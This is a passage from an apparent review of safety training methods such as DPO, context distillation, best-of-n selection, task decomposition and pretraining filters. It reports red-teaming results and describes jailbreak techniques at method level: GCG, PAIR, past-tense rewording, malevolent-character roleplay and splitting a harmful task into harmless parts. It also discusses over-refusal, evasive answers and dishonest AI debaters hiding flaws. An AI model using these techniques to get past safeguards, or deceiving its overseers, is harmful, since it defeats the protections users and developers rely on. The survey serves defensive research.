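|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6–44.1% | 1.5–2.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 2.3–7.0% | 11.1–45.4% |
| SFT, then IPO | 9.9–34.9% | 2.5–5.6% |
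| SFT, then SafeDPO | 3.3–7.6% | 10.9–26.7% |
| SFT, then Suan | 8.2–14.6% | 3.3–5.0% |

DPO made all eight models much safer on harmful requests, but it also made them refuse far more harmless ones and lowered their scores on all three helpfulness tests. SafeDPO damaged some models so badly that their low attack success rates are weak evidence of safety. Suan has the best balance between safety and usefulness, though its settings were chosen partly by measuring performance on three of the benchmarks reported. The experiments included no jailbreaks, and the paper lists resistance to them as a question for future work.

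Only the DPO stage included safety data, so the table does not show that DPO teaches safety better than SFT. A fairer comparison would give SFT the safe answers from the same pairs. Kim and Kim's results offer a rough substitute. Their safety SFT left Llama 3.1 8B with a 25% attack success rate on HarmBench, while DPO brought the same base model to 3%. DPO also caused less over-refusal on XSTest, at 20% compared with 61%. But the DPO run used about a hundred times as many safety examples, which could account for much of the gap, and the two studies used different judges.

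Zhao and colleagues tested DPO against two automated attacks, GCG and PAIR. They used DPO to train three open chat models that had already been through post-training, each on 20,000 pairs, half with harmful prompts and half with harmless ones. GCG uses gradients to search for a string to add to a request. The researchers ran it as a transfer attack, trying strings on models other than the one used to find them. In PAIR, an attacking model rewrites its prompt after reading the target's reply, for up to 20 rounds. The table shows attack success rates before and after DPO.

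| Model | Direct requests | GCG, transferred | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 19.5% → 16.0% | 2.6% → 6.5% | 42% → 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.9% → 29.7% | 23.0% → 34.8% | 68% → 28% |
| Vicuna 7B | 32.5% → 21.2% | 24.7% → 9.5% | 56% → 44% |

DPO reduced the success of direct requests and of PAIR on all three models, but it made two of them more vulnerable to GCG. SafeDPO's effects were even less consistent. On Mistral, it cut PAIR's success rate to 22% but raised GCG's to 53%. A developer who tested only one attack could easily reach the wrong conclusion about whether training had helped.

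B-DPO had the lowest attack success rates on all three models, and on Mistral it reduced GCG's success rate to 18% and PAIR's to 20%. Its advantage was sometimes small. On Vicuna, it beat ordinary DPO against PAIR by two percentage points, or one request out of 50. Even the study's best result against PAIR, 20%, was against a fairly small attacking model from 2023. PAIR does adapt to its target, but attackers now have far stronger models.

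*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) found that DPO produced fewer harmless answers than SFT in a small test. The study trained OPT-350M, a very small model from Meta, on the same preference data using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. On 50 prompts that contained violent keywords, 48% of answers were harmless after SFT, 36% after DPO, and 44% after both, compared with 42% before this training. The abstract describes using both methods as best on every measure, but it was best only on helpfulness and the combined score. With 50 prompts, the gap between 48% and 44% is two answers, and the DPO model trained for half as long as the SFT model. The result is weak evidence against DPO, but it suggests that training on pairs of better and worse answers doesn't automatically make a model safer.

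None of these tests of resistance included a model trained with RLHF on the same data. Mukobi and colleagues did compare SFT and SuperHF with RLHF on the same data, but they measured rewards, calibration, standard benchmarks and GPT-4's preferences, and did not attack the models. Their results support the claim that supervised methods can match RLHF on ordinary quality, but do not show whether the resulting models are easier or harder to jailbreak.

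### Surface cues and more varied data

A common objection to this training is that models learn to refuse certain words and phrasings instead of recognising harm. If so, an attacker could get around a refusal by rewording the request.

Kim and Kim found good evidence that refusal examples teach such cues. A typical safety example begins with a stock apology and then gives reasons for refusing. For 79 harmless XSTest questions, they looked at which words most affected how the model began its answer. After training on typical examples, the main influence was a risky-sounding word in 48 cases and a meaningful part of the question in only seven. After training on the reasons alone, the main influence was a meaningful part of the question in 78 cases.

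They also tested whether the apology becomes attached to particular words. In each version of the training data, they added it only to answers whose prompts contained one chosen word, such as "shoot". The model trained on the "shoot" version complied with 72% of harmless questions containing that word, down from 88% when no answers had the apology. For the other four words, compliance stayed about the same or fell slightly, except for "money", where it fell from 60% to 42%. The apology therefore seems to attach mainly, but not exclusively, to specific words.

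More varied training data reduces this problem. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I…?") still complied too often when the same kind of request came as an instruction ("Write a guide to…"). Including instructions in the training data made it safer. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) shows that putting a harmful request in the past tense also gets around refusals. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests could largely prevent this, including for requests outside the training set. However, over-refusal rose with the share of refusals in the data, and developers can only add examples of weaknesses they already know about.

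More varied training data has also had mixed success in reducing over-refusal. When Kim and Kim replaced the stock apology in refusals with 15 different wordings, Llama 3.1's compliance with harmless XSTest questions rose from 39% to 55%. Removing the apology raised it to 71%, and making the stated reasons specific to the danger in each request raised it to 80%. Lu and colleagues added harmless look-alikes of harmful requests, with helpful answers, to the training data. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's compliance on OR-Bench from 34% to 53% without making the model less safe, but Llama 3 8B stayed at 59%.

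Lu and colleagues got better results by training the models, before any safety fine-tuning, to represent harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes differently in their middle layers. Compliance on OR-Bench then reached 71% for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The rate of safe responses to harmful prompts fell by one or two percentage points, and Llama also lost a little general knowledge.

Reducing models' reliance on surface cues has not made them much harder to jailbreak. Kim and Kim's Llama model trained only on reasons relied far more on a question's meaning, but it still complied with an average of 20% of requests on the four jailbreak-style benchmarks, compared with 21% for the model trained on typical refusals. Reliance on surface cues therefore seems to explain over-refusal better than it explains the success of disguised requests.

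## Prompting, context distillation and choosing among sampled answers

Supervised training usually needs hundreds or thousands of example answers or comparisons, but three other methods need little or no new human writing. Prompting shows a model a few examples of good behaviour every time it answers. Context distillation trains the model to behave as if those examples were still in its prompt. Best-of-n selection samples several answers and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest, though the scoring model may have been trained on human comparisons.

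### Prompting a base model

A base model continues whatever text it is given, so placing a transcript of a helpful assistant before a question tends to produce more helpful answers. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used this as a simple baseline for alignment in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations, totalling 4,600 words, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The team placed these before each user's question. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation.

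The researchers also wrote roughly 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse answer. With the prompt, the models picked the better answer more often, and larger models did better. This was true even for questions about harm, which the prompt never touched on. In a second test, the models continued 1,000 snippets of text, half of them toxic. Without the prompt, larger models' continuations were more toxic. The prompt reduced toxicity, and on the toxic snippets it helped larger models most. The prompt also made small models worse at writing code but made the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models better at it.

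Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to achieve much more. They point out that a prompted model may only be imitating honest-sounding text, and could imply that it can book a flight when it can't. Their tests also used fixed questions and snippets, and nobody tried to find a way around the prompt.

### Context distillation

A long prompt adds computing time to every answer and takes up space that the conversation could use. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would avoid both problems, but it has a different effect from prompting. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list that counts from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas fine-tuning on the list teaches the model that such lists are common but doesn't lead it to start its next piece of text with 64.

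Context distillation keeps the effect of the prompt. The training loss is

KL(π₀(X | C) ‖ π(X)),

where C is the prompt, X is a piece of text, π₀ is the original model and π is the model in training. The KL divergence measures how far the second distribution is from the first. At each position in the text, it is the sum over every possible next token v of

π₀(v | C, earlier text) × log [π₀(v | C, earlier text) / π(v | earlier text)].

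Suppose an answer can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure". With the prompt, the original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Without it, the model gives each 0.5. The loss at this position is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The loss falls to zero when the model gives 0.9 and 0.1 without the prompt.

Context distillation can use almost any training text. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used half pretraining data and half questions from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, each paired with a top-rated answer and formatted as a conversation. The researchers ran the original model on this text with the prompt in front and stored its probabilities as targets, so nobody had to write new answers. In Askell and colleagues' tests, large distilled models were about as non-toxic as prompted ones, and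 contractors preferred the prompted version only about 53% of the time.

One weakness of this recipe is that the model trains on text it did not write. When it answers a user, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore let the model write its own answer without the prompt, and a teacher model that can see the prompt then gives its probabilities for each token. They also swap the two distributions, so the loss at each token is

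KL(π(· | x, earlier tokens) ‖ π₀(· | C, x, earlier tokens)),

where x is the user's input and π₀ is now the teacher. The original loss penalises the model most for neglecting things the prompted model would write. The swapped loss penalises it most for writing things the prompted model would avoid, which suits safety training better.

Llama 3.1 8B classified 70.7% of test cases correctly without a prompt about detecting hateful text and 75.3% with it. Distilling the prompt into the model raised accuracy to 77.2% with the older method and 79.6% with the newer one. Both methods did better than the prompt itself, probably because training also exposed the model to many examples of the task. These results measure how well the model recognises hateful text, which is a different skill from refusing a disguised request.

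### Why selection helps and when it fails

Suppose each sampled answer to a prompt is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, and the scoring model always ranks harmless answers above harmful ones. Best-of-n selection then returns a harmful answer only if all n samples are harmful, which has probability

pⁿ.

If p is 20% and n is 16, the chance of a harmful answer is about seven in a trillion. But an attacker who finds a prompt that raises p to 95% raises that chance to 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. Sending that prompt five times gives the attacker about a 94% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Reducing the chance for a single request to 1% would take 90 samples, or 459 if the attacker found a prompt that raised p to 99%.

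Choosing among sampled answers is very good at removing occasional bad ones but much weaker against a prompt that makes nearly every answer bad. Even a perfect scoring model cannot help if every sampled answer is harmful.

### The 2022 red-teaming study

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), also from Anthropic, was an early controlled comparison of these methods with RLHF. In the study, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on four types of model, each at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

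| Type | How it produced answers | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A base model with one example conversation in its prompt | 5,152 |
| Prompted | The same base model with the 14 conversations, or their effect distilled into it | 21,957 |
| Best of 16 | 16 samples from the prompted model, ranked by a reward model | 3,981 |
| RLHF | The prompted model, trained to score highly on the same reward model | 7,871 |

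Each worker held an open-ended conversation with a randomly assigned model, without knowing which one, and tried to make it say something harmful. After each message, the worker saw two answers and chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers trained the reward model to judge harm using workers' choices in attacks on the largest prompted model, which is why that model received so many attacks. They also used the reward model to score every answer, and took the worst score in each conversation as a second measure of harm.

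Prompted models were not discernibly harder to attack than plain ones, according to the workers' ratings, and at 52 billion parameters the plain model's worst answers scored slightly better. Static tests the year before had suggested that prompting made models more resistant. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed snippets in those tests were less adversarial than a person in conversation. The prompt's lack of examples of refusing may also have mattered.

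Best of 16 was the hardest type to attack at every size, but the researchers' impression was that its answers were often harmless because they were evasive. *Constitutional AI* (2022) traces this habit to feedback from crowdworkers, who rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages. An earlier Anthropic assistant trained on their preferences could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. Some of the resistance of best of 16 may therefore be over-refusal.

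On the reward model's scores, RLHF was the only type that improved with size, and at 52 billion parameters its worst-answer scores matched those of best of 16. But RLHF trains a model to raise those scores, and the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type. The study is therefore weaker evidence that RLHF gets safer with scale than its headline finding suggests.

Best of 16 also relies on human feedback, so its success does not show how well methods without human feedback would work. Best of 16 and RLHF started from the same prompted model and used the same kind of reward model, fitted to the same human comparisons, so comparing them isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The result suggests that a developer can get much of RLHF's resistance without reinforcement learning, by generating 16 samples per answer instead of doing a long training run.

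The test was in one way harder for best-of-16 sampling than ordinary use would be, because the interface showed the two least harmful samples and the worker continued with the worse one. If 95% of samples are harmful, the chance that at least one of those two is harmful is 81%, compared with 44% for the least harmful sample alone.

The ratings were noisy. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, and their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement (0.49 when they judged only whether the attack succeeded). About 50 workers made around 80% of the attacks, although the main results held after the researchers adjusted for differences between workers. The workers also missed at least one weakness. Anthropic's staff got harmful answers from an RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack absent from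 the released dataset.

### System prompts as a safeguard

Post-training now teaches most chat models to follow a system prompt, so a written instruction should have more effect than it had on the base models of 2021, but it is still not dependable. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often fail to apply relevant guardrails in the system prompt or to resolve conflicts between it and the user's messages. Fine-tuning on realistic examples reduced these failures considerably but did not eliminate them.

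Prompting defences do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues broke two such defences, both aimed at prompt injection, in over 95% of adaptive attacks. One marks trusted text with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. Human attackers also beat both easily, with 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second.

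Adding examples of refusals to the prompt helps a little. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), an existing defence of this kind lowered the success rates of four attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 60–77% to 52–66% on HarmBench. Two methods that train the model lowered them to 25–35%. The paper proposes putting one safety example at the end of the input, after anything the attacker has written.

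Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared prompting and training more directly in *PolicyAlign*. They tested three ways of applying one written safety policy: putting it in the system prompt, having a stronger model write example answers for SFT, and distilling the policy's effect into the model with a method close to Ye and colleagues'. In the table, the first figure is the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's disguised requests, and the second is the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answered.

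| Model | No policy | Policy in system prompt | SFT | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.6%, 92.0% | 22.7%, 68.8% | 9.5%, 73.2% | 11.2%, 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.3%, 94.4% | 33.3%, 85.2% | 13.7%, 81.6% | 12.4%, 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 47.8%, 96.4% | 12.6%, 82.4% | 4.6%, 80.0% | 4.8%, 90.4% |

The system prompt clearly helped, but on every model at least twice as many attacks succeeded with it as with either form of training. Testing only with plain harmful requests would have missed this difference, because those succeeded less than 1% of the time on every prompted model, a rate as low as the trained models'.

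Distillation also caused much less over-refusal than the prompt it came from, probably because it used only harmful requests, which gave the policy little chance to change how the model treats harmless ones. But the results depended heavily on the choice of requests. Wu and colleagues kept the ones where the policy changed the model's behaviour most. With randomly chosen requests, the attack success rate for the 7B model was about 26%, nearly double the rate after SFT.

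### Distilled safety prompts under attack

WildJailbreak is a fixed list of prompts, but Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also tried PAIR, an adaptive attack, in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They distilled a safety prompt into five small reasoning models, using answers the models had written without the prompt. For harmless requests, they gave the teacher a different prompt that encouraged helpfulness.

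The wording of the safety prompt strongly affected how safe the distilled model was. Fu and colleagues generated 30 candidate prompts and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one before any training. This rate ranged from 9% to 78% among the three prompts they compared in full. Prompts with higher rates produced safer models after distillation, because a prompt that barely changes the teacher's answers gives the student little to learn.

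Distillation lowered PAIR's success rate on all five models, from 30–50% to 13–34%. This is better than Ganguli and colleagues' results with prompted models would suggest, and the obvious difference is that this prompt was about refusing harm. But a simpler method, ordinary SFT on safe answers sampled from the model with a refusal instruction in place, did better on three of the five. Distillation did best against attacks that force an answer to begin with compliant words. It cut their success rate from 13–53% to below 4%, presumably because the model had learned what the prompted teacher would say next even after such an opening. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) builds on the same idea by giving the attacked request to the student and the clean one to the teacher.

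Jailbreak templates written by people succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts against the distilled 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but at least one template worked for 62% of the 159 harmful behaviours tested. The average rate therefore understates the risk from an attacker who can try every template.

The distilled models also refused more harmless requests. Their refusal rate on the harmless part of WildJailbreak rose from at most 0.5% to between 8% and 21%. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports a related problem in the teacher, which gives short, cautious and less varied answers when its prompt contains safety principles. A student that copies the teacher faithfully will also give answers like these.

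### Selection with an imperfect scoring model

Forcing an answer to begin with compliant words is also a good test of best-of-n selection, because it makes most samples harmful. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAFFRON-1*, tried this attack on Llama 3 8B with a small safety classifier as the scoring model. Drawing more samples made the attack less successful, but it still worked about half the time when best-of-n used around 90 trillion arithmetic operations. With the same amount of computation, the attack worked about 70% and 80% of the time against two more elaborate methods, which score partial answers and search for the best continuation. Both methods used much of that computation to run the classifier. Qiu and colleagues' own search method, which scores all possible next tokens at once, did better than best-of-n.

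Taking more samples can make answers less safe. Developers often use a safety filter to discard bad samples and a separate reward model to pick the best of the rest, but every filter lets a few unsafe answers through. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that if the reward model tends to give some of those answers very high scores, a larger sample is more likely to contain one that scores higher than every safe answer. In the paper's simulation, only 1% of samples were unsafe answers that passed the filter, but their scores varied far more than those of safe answers. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192.

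The effect was much smaller in a real model. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5 7B to each of 714 harmful requests, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and ranked them with the reward model Beaver. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one sample to choose from to 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model, Skywork, and the same samples and filter, the share fell to 6.8%. The number of samples is therefore a poor guide to how safe best-of-n selection is. A developer also needs to know how the reward model ranks the unsafe answers that the filter misses, and an attacker will look for prompts where it ranks them highly.

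## Task decomposition: supervising a hard task through smaller ones

Demonstrations, comparisons and reward models all depend on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, but for some tasks nobody can. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network, which no single person can do or judge well. Years of economic data might show whether a policy was good, but that is too slow for training. A model trained hard on an easier measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, may learn to mislead users into giving high ratings.

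Task decomposition splits a hard task into parts that a person can demonstrate or judge, then uses the answers to the parts to supervise the whole.

### Decompose and respond

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes two operations: decomposing a task, which means asking for answers to simpler tasks, and responding, which means answering a task with the help of those answers, if there are any. The paper's example is writing a research report on ways to limit climate change. One subtask is to list the most promising measures, and it splits again into questions such as how effective reducing food waste is.

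Repeated splitting produces a tree, with the report at the root and questions that a person can answer or check at the leaves. Work at each level uses the answers from the level below. Someone who supervises a task in the middle of the tree reads the answers underneath it without redoing the work behind them. This saves a lot of time, but the supervisor then relies on answers that a model may have got wrong.

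### Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling

Christiano and colleagues call their version iterated amplification. A person, H, answers a question with help from several copies of a model, X. H asks X a series of subquestions, reads its answers and then writes a final answer. X trains to reproduce the answers that H and the copies produce together. If the team does better than X alone, X improves, which makes it a better helper in the next round. Four processes run at the same time:

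1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the researchers record each subquestion and answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H.
3. H′ and X answer many more questions together.
4. X trains on the resulting questions and answers by supervised learning.

One of the five test problems used a permutation, a rule that sends each of 64 numbers to another. Suppose H needs to find where the number 5 ends up after 12 applications of the rule. H asks X where 5 goes after six applications, and X answers 41. H then asks where 41 goes after six more, and X's reply is the answer to the original question. X's replies are random at first, but H can work out two or three applications by looking up the rule. X learns those answers, H and X together can then handle about twice as many applications, and the process repeats.

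X learned all five problems almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while X's training needed only 6,000 to 24,000 queries to H per problem. But H was a hand-written program, and the problems were easy to split. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the training loop is stable, but not that people can split up a problem like economic policy. Christiano and colleagues argue that the splitting need not be efficient, because ten copies of X that do only 10% better than one would still give X something to learn from.

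*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a related method, recursive reward modelling, which replaces imitation with a reward model. Developers first train an agent on tasks that people can judge. That agent then helps people judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. For example, people training an agent to write a fantasy novel would otherwise need to read every draft. Helper agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and people would rate the novel using these reports.

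This works only if judging a task is easier than doing it, and if the helpers cover everything that matters. If nobody checks the dialogue, for example, the new agent may write it in whatever way raises its score on the parts that are checked. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes by one agent lead to larger ones in the next.

Decomposition therefore supplies a training signal that developers can use for imitation or for RLHF. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls it imitative amplification when developers repeatedly train a model to imitate a person who has access to that model. Imitative amplification is a full alternative to RLHF, while recursive reward modelling is closer to RLHF with better-informed judges.

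### Summarising whole books

Wu and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried decomposition on summarising whole books, a task that takes people many hours. A fixed program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, so the model had to learn only how to summarise. A fine-tuned GPT-3 summarised each passage in up to 128 tokens. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, the same model summarised the result, and the process repeated until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages and usually needed three rounds of combining. Each input also included summaries of earlier parts of the book for context.

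People supervised one summary at a time. They first wrote example summaries for supervised fine-tuning, then compared pairs of the model's summaries for RLHF. Each summary received its own reward, so the quality of the final book summary did not directly affect training on the passages. Training started with the opening passages of books, moved on to the first combined summary, and then covered the whole tree of summaries.

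Labels for whole books would have cost over 50 times as much as labels for the smaller tasks. A contractor took more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it. In the time it took to collect 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, contractors could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in pretraining. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores, so Wu and colleagues claim that about 5% of the model's summaries matched human quality. The model's summaries often read like lists of events and were, on average, much worse than people's.

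Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation alone on whole books at 175 billion parameters, and by less at 6 billion, but the models trained with reinforcement learning also had more data. A fairer test used the smaller model on opening passages only. With 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, reinforcement learning did about as well as imitation with 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as much data for each method, reinforcement learning was clearly better. Comparisons also took about a third as long to collect as demonstrations. Imitation can therefore fully replace reinforcement learning, but its returns diminish sooner.

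### Where decomposition breaks down

Some tasks do not divide cleanly into smaller ones. In a mystery novel, an early detail may matter only at the end, after it has been left out of the passage summary. Resentment between two characters may build through moments that are each too minor for a chapter summary. Someone checking each summary against its passage could find nothing wrong and still approve a poor summary of the book.

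Missing context also causes errors. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand in a dance, but the model summarised this as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes the meaning clear. Wu and colleagues suggest that a learned way of splitting books might help, though probably not with themes spread across many chapters.

Errors then pass up the tree. Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than the summaries at any single level. If each of 200 passage summaries has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance that at least one does is 87%, although later summaries will omit some of these mistakes. The labelling rules probably made the problem worse. People judged each summary against the text the model had received, so a faithful summary of an inaccurate summary counted as good. Wu and colleagues wanted people and models to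 consult the original text, but their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

Training also changes the inputs a model receives. Above the leaves of the tree, it learns to combine summaries that an earlier model wrote. Training then changes how it writes, so its own summaries differ from those it learned to combine, and the mismatch grows towards the top. Human judges also agreed less with one another when the inputs were incoherent, which weakened the training signal at higher levels. Both problems may help explain why training on the whole tree did no better than training on the first part alone, but they do not explain why the last 175-billion-parameter model was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation for that decline and could not rule out a bug.

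### Later work on decomposed supervision

Researchers have since applied the same idea to the steps of a model's reasoning. A process reward model estimates whether each step is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one possible reward for step t:

rₜ = log q(zₜ is correct | x, z₁ … zₜ),

where x is the problem, z₁ … zₜ are the steps so far and q is the estimated probability. A step with a 90% chance of being correct earns −0.11, and one with a 50% chance earns −0.69, so training discourages doubtful steps. This has worked well in mathematics. But if the process reward model favours steps that merely look plausible, a model can learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. The usual tests would not necessarily catch this, according to *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), because they measure how well the process reward model finds errors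 in existing reasoning, not what happens when reasoning is optimised against its score.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program can often check individual steps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank such methods for agents doing open-ended work. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), people designed the steps for answering science questions. They started with a trivial decomposition, compared its answers with correct ones, found the step that failed and split it further.

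Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, used a tree of small decisions to work out what a user wants before a model writes the requirements for a website. For each decision, the user chooses between options or ranks them, and can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". Each answer shapes the later questions. The table gives the share of the user's intended requirements that appeared in the final document, averaged over 37 test websites.

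| Model | No interaction | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The headline gain of 54% compares the tree with ordinary conversation on Gemini, where conversation did worse than no interaction. Compared with the better of those two alternatives for each model, the tree's relative gain was 33% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and 4% for Claude. A language model played the user in these tests. The one real user, who tried ten cases with GPT-5, got better documents as the number of decisions grew.

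Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions, using reinforcement learning that penalised questions that drew "don't care" replies. This method needs no reward model fitted to human comparisons, so it also counts as an alternative to RLHF. The average score rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, or to 55.9% when the reward also included how well the documents matched the user's intentions.

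Other researchers have tried to supervise tasks that are hard to divide. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the supervision by expertise instead. An expert who doesn't know the right answer can still rule out a wrong one in their own field, and the model learns from these exclusions. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique is easier still. It reports experiments with people and with AI that support this.

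A remaining difficulty is combining the results of the smaller tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider how people might use AI agents' research to decide whether a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten studies that each find no sign of this, and each pass a careful check, could still all be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. Existing methods have no good way to account for such shared errors. Some of the smaller tasks will also need judgements on which experts disagree, so decomposition helps only if those judgements are easier than the original one. Bowkis and colleagues regard whether they are easier as an open question for alignment research.

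### Resistance to adversarial prompts

None of the experiments that trained models on decomposed tasks, whether toy problems, book summaries or website requirements, tested them with adversarial prompts, so they provide no direct evidence about resistance to jailbreaks. The book-summary model was meant to preserve a book's meaning, which Wu and colleagues warn could include harmful or biased content, and it was not trained to refuse anything.

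The argument for decomposition is that manipulation has to enter at some step, and someone who checks every step may notice it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test. It prompted an Anthropic model, already trained with RLHF, to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The model was 86.0% accurate with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 81.8% accurate when it split each question into subquestions and answered each one in a separate context, without seeing the original question.

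The ranking reversed when the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21.3 percentage points, to about 65%, with ordinary reasoning, but by only 9.2 points, to about 73%, when the model answered subquestions in separate contexts. When it wrote and answered the subquestions in a single context, accuracy fell by 29.1 points, more than when it answered with no reasoning at all. The protection therefore seems to come from keeping the user's suggestion away from the subquestions. However, the test used one fixed sentence to suggest wrong answers to ordinary questions, and a model that resists it might still comply with a disguised harmful request.

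Checking steps is also useful only if the steps determine the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted mistakes into the reasoning and found that the final answer changed 33.6% of the time when the model answered subquestions separately, compared with 9.6% for ordinary reasoning. The stated steps therefore mattered more with separate subquestions, though this would presumably also help an attacker who planted a false step. After iterated amplification, there may be no steps to check. The trained model, X, learns to answer directly, and Christiano and colleagues note that it may solve the problem in a completely different way from the person who split it up. Wu and colleagues' system still builds a tree of summaries for every book, so a reader can trace a suspicious claim back to its passage.

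A dishonest system that chooses the steps can hide a flaw in them even when the steps are visible. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) studies debates in which one AI splits a claim into smaller claims and another looks for a mistake. The first AI can split an easy question into parts so difficult that neither AI can find the flaw, even when both know there is one. This happened in earlier experiments with people, without anyone planning it.

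In their solution, the second AI instead estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The first AI must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. If it can't find a bad estimate, it loses, so hiding a flaw from everyone no longer helps it win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average with computing effort comparable to its opponent's. However, the method also rejects correct arguments whose conclusions would change with small shifts in the estimates. The proof covers a dishonest AI in a debate, but not a user who attacks a model through its prompt.

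Such a user may not need to hide a flaw, because a harmless step can still serve a harmful purpose. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that leading AI agents refuse far less often when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. This is a problem for step-by-step checking, because the separation that kept a user's wrong suggestion out of the subquestions would also keep the task's purpose from whoever checks a single part. Showing the checker the whole task would help, but for the hardest tasks the checker would again have to judge something too large for one person to understand.

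## Building human preferences and safety into pretraining data

Most of the methods described so far, including PALMS, start with a base model that has already learned from web text containing harmful passages. Post-training then has to keep the model from using some of what it learned. Developers can instead delete, label or rewrite harmful passages in the pretraining text.

### Filters, labels and penalties

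An early comparison of these options is *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave every sentence x in the training text a score R(x). For toxicity, the score was minus the probability that the sentence was toxic, according to an automatic classifier trained on online comments. Ordinary pretraining lowers −log π(x) for every document. Filtering uses the loss

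−log π(x) if the average score of the document's sentences is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.

In practice this means discarding the low-scoring documents and going over the others more than once.

Conditional training keeps every document but puts a control token before each sentence, marking it as good or bad. The loss for a document with n sentences is

−log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ),

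where cᵢ is the good token if R(xᵢ) ≥ t and the bad token otherwise. The model learns what both kinds of sentence look like. To get good text from it later, the developer starts its output with the good token.

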